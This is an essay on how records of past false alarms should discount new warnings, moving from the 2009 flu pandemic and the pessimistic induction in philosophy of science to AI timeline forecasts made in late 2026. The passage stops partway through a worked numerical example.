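Critics accused WHO of inventing an emergency. In early May 2009 it had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses, which critics saw as changing the definition in order to declare a pandemic. WHO answered that its formal criteria had always been about how far a virus spread, not how severe it was. In June 2010 journalists writing in the *British Medical Journal* reported that makers of pandemic drugs had paid some of the experts behind WHO's earlier guidance on those drugs. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe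 complained of unjustified fear and wasted public money.

In 2011, an independent committee chaired by the physician Harvey Fineberg reported that it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the declaration. But it criticized WHO for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret and for not acknowledging that critics had reasonable concerns. It also concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

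The argument about definitions affects which warnings count as correct. The new virus did spread around the world, as the warning had predicted, but the fear that it would kill on the scale of 1918 proved wrong. Calling the whole episode a false alarm counts a correct forecast of spread as a failed forecast of severity.

| Episode | Warning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | A widespread epidemic the next winter | No spread beyond one army base | False alarm |
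| H5N1, 2000s | A deadly virus might begin to spread between people | Hundreds of cases, mostly caught from birds | False alarm if the warning was for that decade; otherwise still open |
| H1N1, 2009 | A pandemic, possibly severe | A pandemic with a death toll close to seasonal flu | Real event, milder than feared |
| COVID-19, 2020 | A severe pandemic | About 15 million more deaths than normal in two years | Real event, as severe as many had feared |

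### Trust and preparation before 2020

France shows possible signs of complacency after the 2009 pandemic. The government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people took it. In national surveys, the share of adults who said they were unfavorable to vaccination in general rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. Such a large change suggests real damage, though disputes about the vaccine's safety and the way officials ran the campaign probably contributed as much as the mildness of the disease.

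France's state stockpile of surgical masks also shrank, from about a billion in 2009 to about 117 million when COVID-19 arrived. Politicians had mocked Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister in 2009, for overspending, which would have given her successors a reason to spend less. But the state had also passed some responsibility for masks to employers, and in 2018 inspectors found that much of the remaining stock was unusable. The United States failed to replace tens of millions of respirators it had handed out in 2009, which looks more like a budget problem than a loss of belief in pandemics.

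Britain is a counterexample. Officials there kept an influenza pandemic near the top of their list of national risks throughout the 2010s, despite the embarrassment over the 65,000 figure. The first report of the public inquiry into COVID-19, published in 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. British plans assumed influenza and gave little thought to stopping a virus from spreading.

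The evidence of a cry-wolf effect is fairly strong for French attitudes to vaccines but weak for preparation in general. Nobody can observe what these countries would have stockpiled if the 2009 virus had never appeared.

### Why the oil record carried over and the flu record did not

On January 30, 2020, WHO declared the new coronavirus an international emergency, and on March 11 it called the outbreak a pandemic. Someone who remembered the 2009 flu pandemic might have expected another mild disease. Whether that was reasonable depends on why the 2009 pandemic had been mild.

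One reason was that many older people had antibodies from related influenza viruses that circulated when they were young, which protected the age group that flu is most likely to kill. Few people had comparable protection against the new coronavirus, and it proved most dangerous to the old. A closer precedent was SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 of about 8,100 known patients in 2002 and 2003 before health workers contained it. SARS suggested that a new coronavirus could be very deadly, but also that it might be stopped.

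The two warnings did share a source, WHO. A listener who thought the organization exaggerated every outbreak could fairly give its declaration less weight. But distrust of WHO was no reason to ignore the overwhelmed hospitals in Wuhan and then in northern Italy, which people could see without reading a WHO statement. Nor was it a reason to put the risk of a pandemic below its base rate. Counting the mild one in 2009, influenza pandemics had occurred about once every 25 years (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009).

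An oil forecaster who estimated the recoverable total in the old way was almost certain to repeat the old error, even with new data. The specific reason the 2009 pandemic turned out mild was absent in 2020, so most of the record of false alarms about pandemics did not apply then. Someone who knew only that both fields had a history of false alarms could not have distinguished the two cases.

These two cases illustrate the distinction, but we can't use them to estimate how often long-range warnings come true. They are well known because the errors were dramatic, and they are not a random sample of all such warnings.

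Shared error can also make people worry too little. British planners had studied pandemics for years, but most assumed the next one would be influenza, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

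## Whether a new method cancels an old record

Forecasters who know about earlier false alarms often answer that their method is new. Campbell and Laherrère gave this answer in 1998, then repeated an old mistake about how much oil companies could recover. Tsunami forecasters could have given the same answer once they had deep-ocean sensors, and they would have been right about waves from distant earthquakes. Someone who hears this answer from an AI forecaster has to work out which case it resembles.

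### The argument from novelty

Earlier AI forecasters had new evidence too. Simon and Newell had some of the first programs that could prove theorems, and Moravec and Vinge had decades of data on computing power. If forecasters who turn out wrong have new evidence as often as those who turn out right, the newness of the evidence should not by itself change anyone's credence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts a similar argument about science that the novelist Leo Tolstoy made in 1893. Tolstoy wrote that scientists kept abandoning celebrated discoveries as mistakes, so some of the science of his day would come to look like medieval scholasticism. This would not follow if the nineteenth century were an exception, but Tolstoy called that "a supposition we have no right to make."

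The best reply is that old errors bear on a new forecast only if whatever caused them also affects the new one. Also, before something happens for the first time, every forecast date that has already passed was wrong. In 1996, a year before Deep Blue won, anyone judging Simon and Newell's chess forecast only by its missed date would have had more reason than ever to doubt it.

The physiologist Charles Richet gave Tolstoy's side a similar answer in 1895. In 1823 the researchers Prevost and Dumas had written that failed attempts to isolate the coloring matter of blood made it almost certain that nobody would ever find it. Forty years later, scientists had isolated and analyzed that substance, hemoglobin. Richet's example shows that a long run of failures can end, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

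Suppose 20 forecasters each used a new method and only one was right. If the next forecaster's method is also new, that alone leaves the chance of being right at about 1 in 20. But suppose 15 of the 19 failures came from treating success on small problems as a step toward success on large ones, and neither the successful forecaster nor the newcomer did this. The newcomer then belongs with the other five forecasters, and because four of those five also failed, the chance rises only to 1 in 5.

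This reasoning is easy to abuse. With 19 failures to look through, a forecaster can always find some feature that most of them had and the new forecast lacks, such as having been published on paper. The reasoning holds only if that feature plausibly caused the failures.

### Discarded scientific theories

Philosophers of science have argued about this problem for decades. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are probably at least approximately true, because otherwise their success would be a miracle. The usual objection, called the pessimistic induction, is that many successful theories of the past were false, so many of today's probably are too.

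Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) listed a dozen theories that had once been successful but relied on things that do not exist. Those things included the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston that chemists thought burning materials released, and the ether that was supposed to carry light waves. Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had explained a broad range of things well and made predictions that came true. He wrote that for every highly successful past theory whose basic entities we still believe in, one could find half a dozen whose entities we have given up.

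Some realists replied that their view covered only "mature" sciences. Laudan objected that they tended to define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which made their claim true by definition. The ether theories also came from mathematical physics, which is mature if any science is. A defender of AI forecasts who blames every failed date on amateurs likewise needs a definition of "amateur" that does not depend on who turned out to be wrong.

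The philosopher Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that the pessimistic induction ignores base rates. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every true theory is successful, 5% of false theories are successful, and only 1 theory in 50 is true. Out of 1,000 theories, 69 are successful, of which 20 are true and 49 are false. A successful theory therefore has only a 29% chance of being true, even though success is a good test of truth. If half of all theories were true, a successful theory would have a 95% chance of being true.

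Laudan's ratio of six to one is therefore compatible with success being a very good test of truth. If 1 theory in 121 is true, and every true theory and 5% of the false ones succeed, there will be six successful false theories for every successful true one. In the terms used for warnings, success would have a false alarm ratio of 86% but a false alarm rate of only 5%, so it would multiply the odds that a theory is true by 20.

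Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, applied the same objection to both sides. The realists' argument that science is too successful to be false also needs a base rate, and Magnus and Callender thought nobody could supply one because there is no neutral way to count theories. They compared the past to an urn filled with balls from a larger urn. Even a random sample from the smaller urn reveals the larger urn's mix of true and false theories only if the two mixes are the same, which the two sides dispute.

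In AI forecasting, the realists' argument becomes the claim that recent systems are too impressive for the forecasts to fail again. This claim is incomplete in the same way as the argument from failed dates. Impressive systems make a forecast more likely to be right only if such systems are more common shortly before human-level AI than long before it. Even then, the forecast's final probability depends on how probable it was before considering those systems.

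A listener who uses the success rate of similar forecasters as the probability of a new forecast may be ignoring how rare the predicted event is. A weather forecaster who is right 90% of the time may still probably be wrong on the day they announce snow in July, because snow in July is so rare. The listener's approach resembles calibrationism, a philosophical thesis that ties rational credence to expected reliability. *The Fallacy of Calibrationism* (Isaacs 2021) argues that this thesis also relies on the base-rate fallacy.

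Magnus and Callender recommended replacing "wholesale" arguments about science in general with "retail" arguments about particular claims. The physicist Max Planck came to accept atoms because of specific arguments and experiments, and nobody settled the matter by asking how often theories about atoms had been true. Retail arguments can also use base rates if there is an independent way to find them. Physicists looking for the W particle had to know how often other events would mimic it, and they could calculate this from separately tested theories.

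### Whether recent science is different

Other realists have argued that modern science differs in kind from the science on Laudan's list. Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, pointed out that scientists have done at least 80% of all scientific work since 1950, and argued that practically all of the most successful theories had been stable since then. He concluded that Laudan's examples were a poor guide to the rest of science because they came from its small, early part.

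The philosopher Brad Wray replied that earlier scientists could have said the same. In 1950 they could have pointed to the great volume of work since 1890, and in 1890 to the work since 1830. But later scientists overturned theories from both periods. Wray objects in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science* (2018) that Fahrbach and others tacitly claim a special privilege for recent theories.

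The arithmetic supports Wray on one point. If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, seven eighths of all the work ever done will always fall within the last 60 years. The recent share of AI research will likewise stay constant for as long as the field grows at a steady exponential rate. Every generation in a growing field can therefore say that most of the work is recent, so this is a poor reason to think that one generation is special. The growth may still matter in other ways, for example by increasing the number of attempts each year, as in Davidson's model.

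Fahrbach's claim about stability is more informative, because it could have been false. But six decades without a major upset do not prove it. The wave theory of light became successful in the 1820s, and most physicists still believed in the ether in 1890. More papers do not mean proportionally more progress, since advances usually take more work once researchers have found the basic results.

Wray's argument also has a weakness, because scientists at different times may make the same claim without being equally justified. Taken to its extreme, the pessimistic induction would make Einstein's theory of gravity as likely to be overturned as the crystalline spheres, despite far better evidence. In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach shifts the defense from the amount of work to the evidence, arguing that the best current theories have had much more predictive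 success than any refuted theory.

This defense is better because we can check it one theory at a time. For forecasting, we can check whether a new method has already predicted things that older methods got wrong, and how difficult those predictions were. A method that has correctly forecast several years of intermediate results has an advantage that Simon and Newell could not claim in 1957, however new their programs were.

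A failed forecast, like a failed theory, may also be partly right. Physicists gave up the ether but kept the equations Augustin-Jean Fresnel had used to describe how light reflects, and many scientific realists say we should trust the parts of a theory that produced its successes. Vinge's picture also has separate parts, a trend in computing power and an assumption about what that power will lead to. If the trend holds but superhuman intelligence has not arrived by his deadline of 2030, the failure will count mainly against the assumption.

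### How dated forecasts differ from theories

Magnus and Callender used the example of a disease that always produces visible symptoms in the end, so that doctors can eventually tell which positive tests were wrong. Nothing comparable ever reveals which theories are true, so nobody can count the true ones. Dated forecasts, however, can be checked once the date arrives. The record of failed dates is therefore easier to interpret than Laudan's list, and the complaint that nobody could ever know the base rate is weaker.

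The AI record is weaker evidence than Laudan's in two other ways. His examples came from physics, chemistry, medicine, geology and other fields, and the failure of one did not guarantee the failure of another, whereas the failed AI forecasts all missed because the same event had not happened. Laudan's theories had also been successful before they failed, which made their failure surprising. Few of the early AI forecasters had a method that had already proved itself, so their failures are weaker evidence about a method that has.

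The largest difference is in what a failure rules out. Physicists who abandoned the ether concluded that it had never existed, but the failure of a forecast of human-level AI by 1980 does not rule out human-level AI in 2040. A pessimistic induction over dates can support the conclusion that the next date is probably wrong, but not that the event will never happen.

Lists of failures can also mislead because of how people choose what goes on them. Moti Mizrahi, a critic of the pessimistic induction, drew 40 scientific theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them and had abandoned only 15%. His sample is a useful check on lists of famous mistakes, as Armstrong and Sotala's collection was for AI forecasts. It is much weaker evidence that most theories are true, because a similar survey in 1850 would also have found that scientists accepted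 most of the theories of their day.

### Rules that are almost always right

Some people argue against worrying about AI by citing unrelated past fears. Scott Alexander discusses one version, the argument that people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too. He tries several ways of making sense of this and finds none convincing.

The coffee story may be meant to remind listeners of many other needless panics. But listeners can also think of dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline. To draw a conclusion, they would need to know which mistake is more common, and hardly anyone who tells such stories has counted. A single story from someone who went looking for it is almost no evidence, because that person could have found one whether needless panics were common or rare.

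Alexander admits he liked an argument of the same form when it favored his own side. His example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one might be possible. This may make someone who is absolutely certain that superhuman AI is impossible slightly less certain, but it is no more useful than the story of coffee for estimating how probable such AI is.

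Failed predictions of when AI would arrive are more relevant than false alarms about coffee, because they concern the same event and sometimes rely on the same reasoning. Alexander's objection applies fully to someone who cites one embarrassing forecast, but it is weaker against someone who has collected the forecasts systematically and can explain why they failed.

In another essay, Alexander approaches the subject from the opposite side and grants that "nothing will happen" is usually correct. His example is a security guard at a pillow store who hears noises at night that always turn out to be the wind. Eventually the guard stops checking and assumes there are no robbers. That assumption is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be just as useful to the store.

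The essay's most useful example is a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally raise the alarm. Others secretly rely on a rock with the words "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the advisers who use the rock. Eventually only those advisers are left, and the volcano erupts.

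The rock's record is worth little. If the chance of an eruption is 0.1% a year, the chance of 500 years without one is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so an adviser who always says no will probably have a perfect record after five centuries. Suppose an honest adviser catches 90% of eruptions and raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet years. Over the same period, this adviser will raise about five false alarms on average and will probably have no hits. Yet each alarm multiplies the odds of an eruption by 90, raising its probability from 0.1% to about 8%.

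People who have always denied that human-level AI was near have been right every time, but so has anyone who gave the same answer without looking at the evidence. Their record does little to show that they could recognize when it really was near. Some of them, such as Dreyfus, had good reasons, and those reasons deserve credit that the record alone does not.

Alexander also warns about counting the rule twice. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may ask several experts, hear that they all agree, and become 99.999% sure. If the experts were relying on the same rule, the listener has lowered their estimate of the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 without any new evidence.

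The rule is still useful in some cases. As the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, such a rule is appealing if you only need an answer that is almost always right. It works well for someone deciding whether to read another press release about a revolutionary gadget. It doesn't work for the guard, because the rule always misses the robbery, which is the only thing that makes the job worth doing.

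### Judging the argument instead of the forecaster

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about how far to trust one prominent forecaster, uses past mistakes more carefully. Part of its case concerns a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from modest to superhuman abilities very quickly. Its main claim here, as clarified, is that it was unreasonable to be highly confident of a fast takeoff in the early and mid-2000s, because the arguments had significant gaps. Supporters had not yet dealt with many possible reasons to expect a slower takeoff, and some people became much more sympathetic to that view once others published those reasons.

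This is fairer than counting missed dates because it identifies a cause of error that could also be present in a new argument, and readers can check for it. The author did not claim that a consensus now existed against a fast takeoff. People can disagree about what counts as a mistake, even for a single forecaster. After readers suggested a more favorable interpretation of another example, the author said the example needed more caveats or should perhaps be removed.

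Yudkowsky had earlier given a general reason for paying less attention to who is speaking, in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If they only assert their claims, a listener should trust the geologist far more. But if both present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist has at most a small advantage.

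His example of a sprinkler makes the reason easier to see. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it is running there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise that to 90%, and the time of day no longer matters, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. Knowing that the sprinkler is on "screens off" the time of day.

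Similarly, the truth of a claim affects what experts believe mainly by producing good arguments for it. An expert's belief is a clue that such arguments exist. A listener who can examine the arguments directly no longer needs the clue:

probability of the claim, given the argument and the expert's belief = probability of the claim, given the argument

A forecaster's record, like an expert's reputation, may matter only as a clue to how good the argument is. If so, a listener who can judge the argument directly should set the record aside. Similarly, an earthquake's magnitude matters much less to tsunami forecasters once a sensor has measured the wave.

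Yudkowsky acknowledged several limits. An argument is just impressive noise to listeners who can't follow it. Experts are more likely to know about counterevidence the argument leaves out, and some steps depend on judgment that takes decades to acquire. If he and E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on Bayesian probability, made exactly the same statement about the subject, he thought Jaynes deserved slightly more trust. But when Yudkowsky found a minor mistake in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra settled who was right.

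Forecasts are usually harder to check than algebra. The listener has only an impression of how good the argument is, and a record of failures affects how far to trust that impression. If capable people examined earlier arguments in detail, found them convincing and were wrong, then arguments in this field can seem better than they are. Muehlhauser acknowledges this danger when he guesses that, after a short study, he might have shared the early optimism.

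In an invented example, a listener thinks that 20% of arguments for a date are sound. Careful readers approve 90% of sound arguments and, the listener assumes, 30% of unsound ones. The listener then learns from the record that careful readers have approved 60% of unsound arguments. The table compares this with a claim that a computer can check, where the error rate is also twice what the listener assumed but much lower.

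| Method of checking | Unsound arguments approved, before and after learning the record | Chance that an approved argument is sound, before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading | 30%, then 60% | 43% | 27% |
| Computer check | 0.1%, then 0.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |

The record matters a great deal to the reader but hardly at all to someone with the computer check. Most AI forecasts include both steps that can be checked directly and steps that can't. A listener can test whether a system performs a task, so old failures are nearly irrelevant to that step. They still count when the forecast moves from today's performance to a date for human-level AI, because that step depends on judgment.

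A careful reader also cannot find an objection that nobody has thought of. Someone in 2005 might have checked every step of the case for a fast takeoff and still missed counterarguments that appeared years later. The philosopher Kyle Stanford bases a newer version of the pessimistic induction on this problem. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory when the evidence supported another equally well, because nobody had thought of the alternative.

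A new method can remove a known mistake, but it is harder to show that the method no longer leaves out difficulties forecasters don't know about. For example, early AI researchers who did not know how hard everyday skills would be for machines could not have included that difficulty in their forecasts.

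## What discount today's AI forecasts deserve

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters said that AI that outperforms the best human experts could arrive within about a year. Others still expect it to take until the 2040s. How much the old failures count against each forecast depends on what it has in common with them, and on whether the forecaster has previously predicted dates that proved wrong.

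### Forecasts in late 2026

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's latest forecasts for the arrival of two kinds of AI. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once a company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the best human researchers without any AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher standard than human-level AI. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much.

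Their main new evidence came from METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems and spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR combined many test results into one score and estimated that Anthropic's internal models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also guessed that AI's contribution to research explained about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's help alone would mean progress at 1.7 times the old pace. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

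The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind at about the same time. In a 2025 interview on the Limitless Podcast, he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

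Patel's main reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. AI systems are very good at well-defined problems with checkable answers. Mathematicians also want to understand their subject, while AI developers mostly want a recipe that makes their models better. Patel therefore thinks that AI systems' persistence will be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a more alarming forecast in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Elon Musk's August forecast has about the same deadline, the end of 2027.

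Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, he doubted that better AI could keep improving itself rapidly without more computing power and data (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In a 2025 podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in law, finance, farming and transport as well as more horsepower. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is now 2040, roughly 15 years earlier than the episode's title implies.

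Surveys and forecasting platforms give a wider range of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters," people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 about "high-level machine intelligence," meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The figures below for Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, come from the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source.

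| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, August 2026 | Superhuman performance at anything digital | End of 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| *AI 2027* authors, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
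| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, by the panel's definition | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |

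In the last row, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% and 40%. These dates should be later than dates for the technology alone, because they include the time it takes to convince most of the panel.

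### Recent dates that failed or moved

In September 2026, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, from the website AI Forecast Ledger, counted one hit and four misses among the forecasts it had settled. The hit was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One miss was Geoffrey Hinton's old forecast that AI would replace radiologists. The other three came from heads of AI companies, and how much each should count depends partly on its original wording.

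- **Musk**'s April 2024 forecast, AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, is a failed date.
- **Dario Amodei** of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. That was false of software in general by September, although Amodei did not say whose code the figure covered.
- **Sam Altman** of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger scores this as a miss, but saying that something may happen leaves very little to score.

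Only Musk's predicted date was for anything like human-level AI. The Ledger also selects "the loudest public predictions," so its 20% success rate is a poor estimate of the rate for forecasts in general.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when work on it began. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The November forecast moved the dates earlier again.

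Changing a median is different from missing a date, because a median should move later when time passes without the event, as in the desk problem. Revisions in both directions suggest that the forecasters are responding to evidence, which is a better sign than a date that is always one year away. But such large changes within a few months also show how uncertain the estimates are.

Other recent forecasts were much too late. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one in 2026, about 28 years early, and Patel notes that it took 88 hours. Todd himself had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In 2025, when the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt forecast rapid progress in mathematics, the AI critic Gary Marcus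 called it "pure fantasy."

The expert panel also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In April 2026, its median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

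Todd found that company leaders were the main group to expect progress too soon, though only by a little. Someone who assumed that events promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. The same adjustment turns "within a year" into one to three years. This correction is useful for near-term products and test scores, but nobody can yet check whether it works for human-level AI.

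### Errors that old and new forecasts may share

Simon and Newell generalized from a few programs to almost all thought. METR's score covers many more tasks, but most of them have clear goals and checkable results. Extending the score from those tasks to AI research, and from AI research to every kind of expertise, still requires judgment. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics.

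In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, at a barely sufficient quality.

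This makes it unlikely that recent progress is confined to mathematics and coding. That progress also looks slower and smoother than the progress behind the 2027 forecasts, and it leaves out physical work and any text-based tasks that language models can't attempt. One of Patel's readers objected that AI was not transforming their job. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

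Incentives are another possible source of shared error. Heads of AI companies gain investors and recruits when people believe that powerful AI is close. The *AI 2027* team has no product to sell, but it has a well-known scenario to defend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) admits that the team might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming its existing views when choosing numbers for its model. The team tried to avoid this by choosing them before looking at the model's results, although Lifland did look at the results of a simplified version.

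Some of the evidence for today's AI forecasts comes from people inside the AI companies. In surveys, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast at first and four times as fast seven months later. METR's own study of developers found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo settled on a factor of two. METR's report on Anthropic concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version leaves out the specific evidence for this.

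Many of the people now forecasting an early date also know and influence one another. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write the essay in which Patel announced his change of mind. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, where Christiano once led alignment research, and Patel has interviewed both. Kokotajlo also adjusted one of his model's inputs partly out of deference to other researchers, which made his forecast later but still less independent.

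Today's AI forecasts also share evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many people changing their forecast dates in response to the METR report. He thought they were moving in the right direction, but that much of this evidence had been available for months. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

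Agreement within one forecast can mislead in the same way. In August, Kokotajlo was impressed that three methods of estimating when the automated coder would arrive gave nearly the same answer. The methods used different data (coding speed, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete), but Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three. If he was generally too optimistic, all three dates would be too early.

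Definitions in AI forecasts are sometimes as vague as they were in the 1960s. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* ended its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027", which it did not define. Lee (2026) asks in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how anyone will be able to score that prediction. The report scores its own forecasts each year, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous ten, but without a definition of AGI, Benaich could defend almost any verdict on this one.

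Even carefully defined questions can produce inconsistent forecasts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this gap to the time needed to put machines to work, but the instructions for both questions were to consider only what was feasible. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many answers depended on the wording. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions and reporting a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

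### What the early forecasters did not have

Today's forecasters can compare several years of test results and find out within months that a trend has changed, whereas the early forecasters had no long series of measurements. METR's estimate of the acceleration has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, and the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. Even at the low end, where there was hardly any acceleration, scores were still rising at least as fast as before.

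Forecasters can also point to AI doing some of the research. Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. When Good imagined machines designing better machines in 1965, no machine was doing such work. The remaining work may be harder to automate, so forecasters who extrapolate this trend could still predict full automation too early.

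The *AI 2027* scenario also made many predictions for 2025 and 2026 that people can already check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August they put the pace at 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The scenario predicted that China would bring its AI projects together by mid-2026 and that American companies would have much better security, and neither seems to have happened. It also underestimated revenue, an important measure. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Overall, the scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but it was still far more accurate than anything in the record from the 1960s.

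This success supports the part of the method that tracks near-term progress. It offers less support for the later part of the scenario, in which AI speeds up its own development until it surpasses everyone, because the dates for that part have only begun to arrive. The November forecast also relies partly on a model that had just given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration METR reported. The forecast's median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher comes only from the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and such improbable futures are a weak basis for so exact a date. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

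Deliberate delays will make the forecasts harder to score. At the start of December 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed reports that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model over safety concerns and that OpenAI had also called for a slower pace. The *AI 2027* forecasts assume no substantial slowdown. If companies pause for a year and the predicted AI does not arrive in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. A two-week pause, however, should not excuse a missed forecast. Readers could judge the outcome more fairly if the forecasts specified in advance how long a delay would count as substantial.

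### A worked discount

The following invented example turns distrust of a forecaster into a number. Suppose that, before hearing a forecast, a listener gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date. A reliable forecaster would announce that date with probability 0.9 if it is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. An unreliable forecaster would announce it with probability 0.9 either way. If q is the probability that this forecaster is reliable, then:

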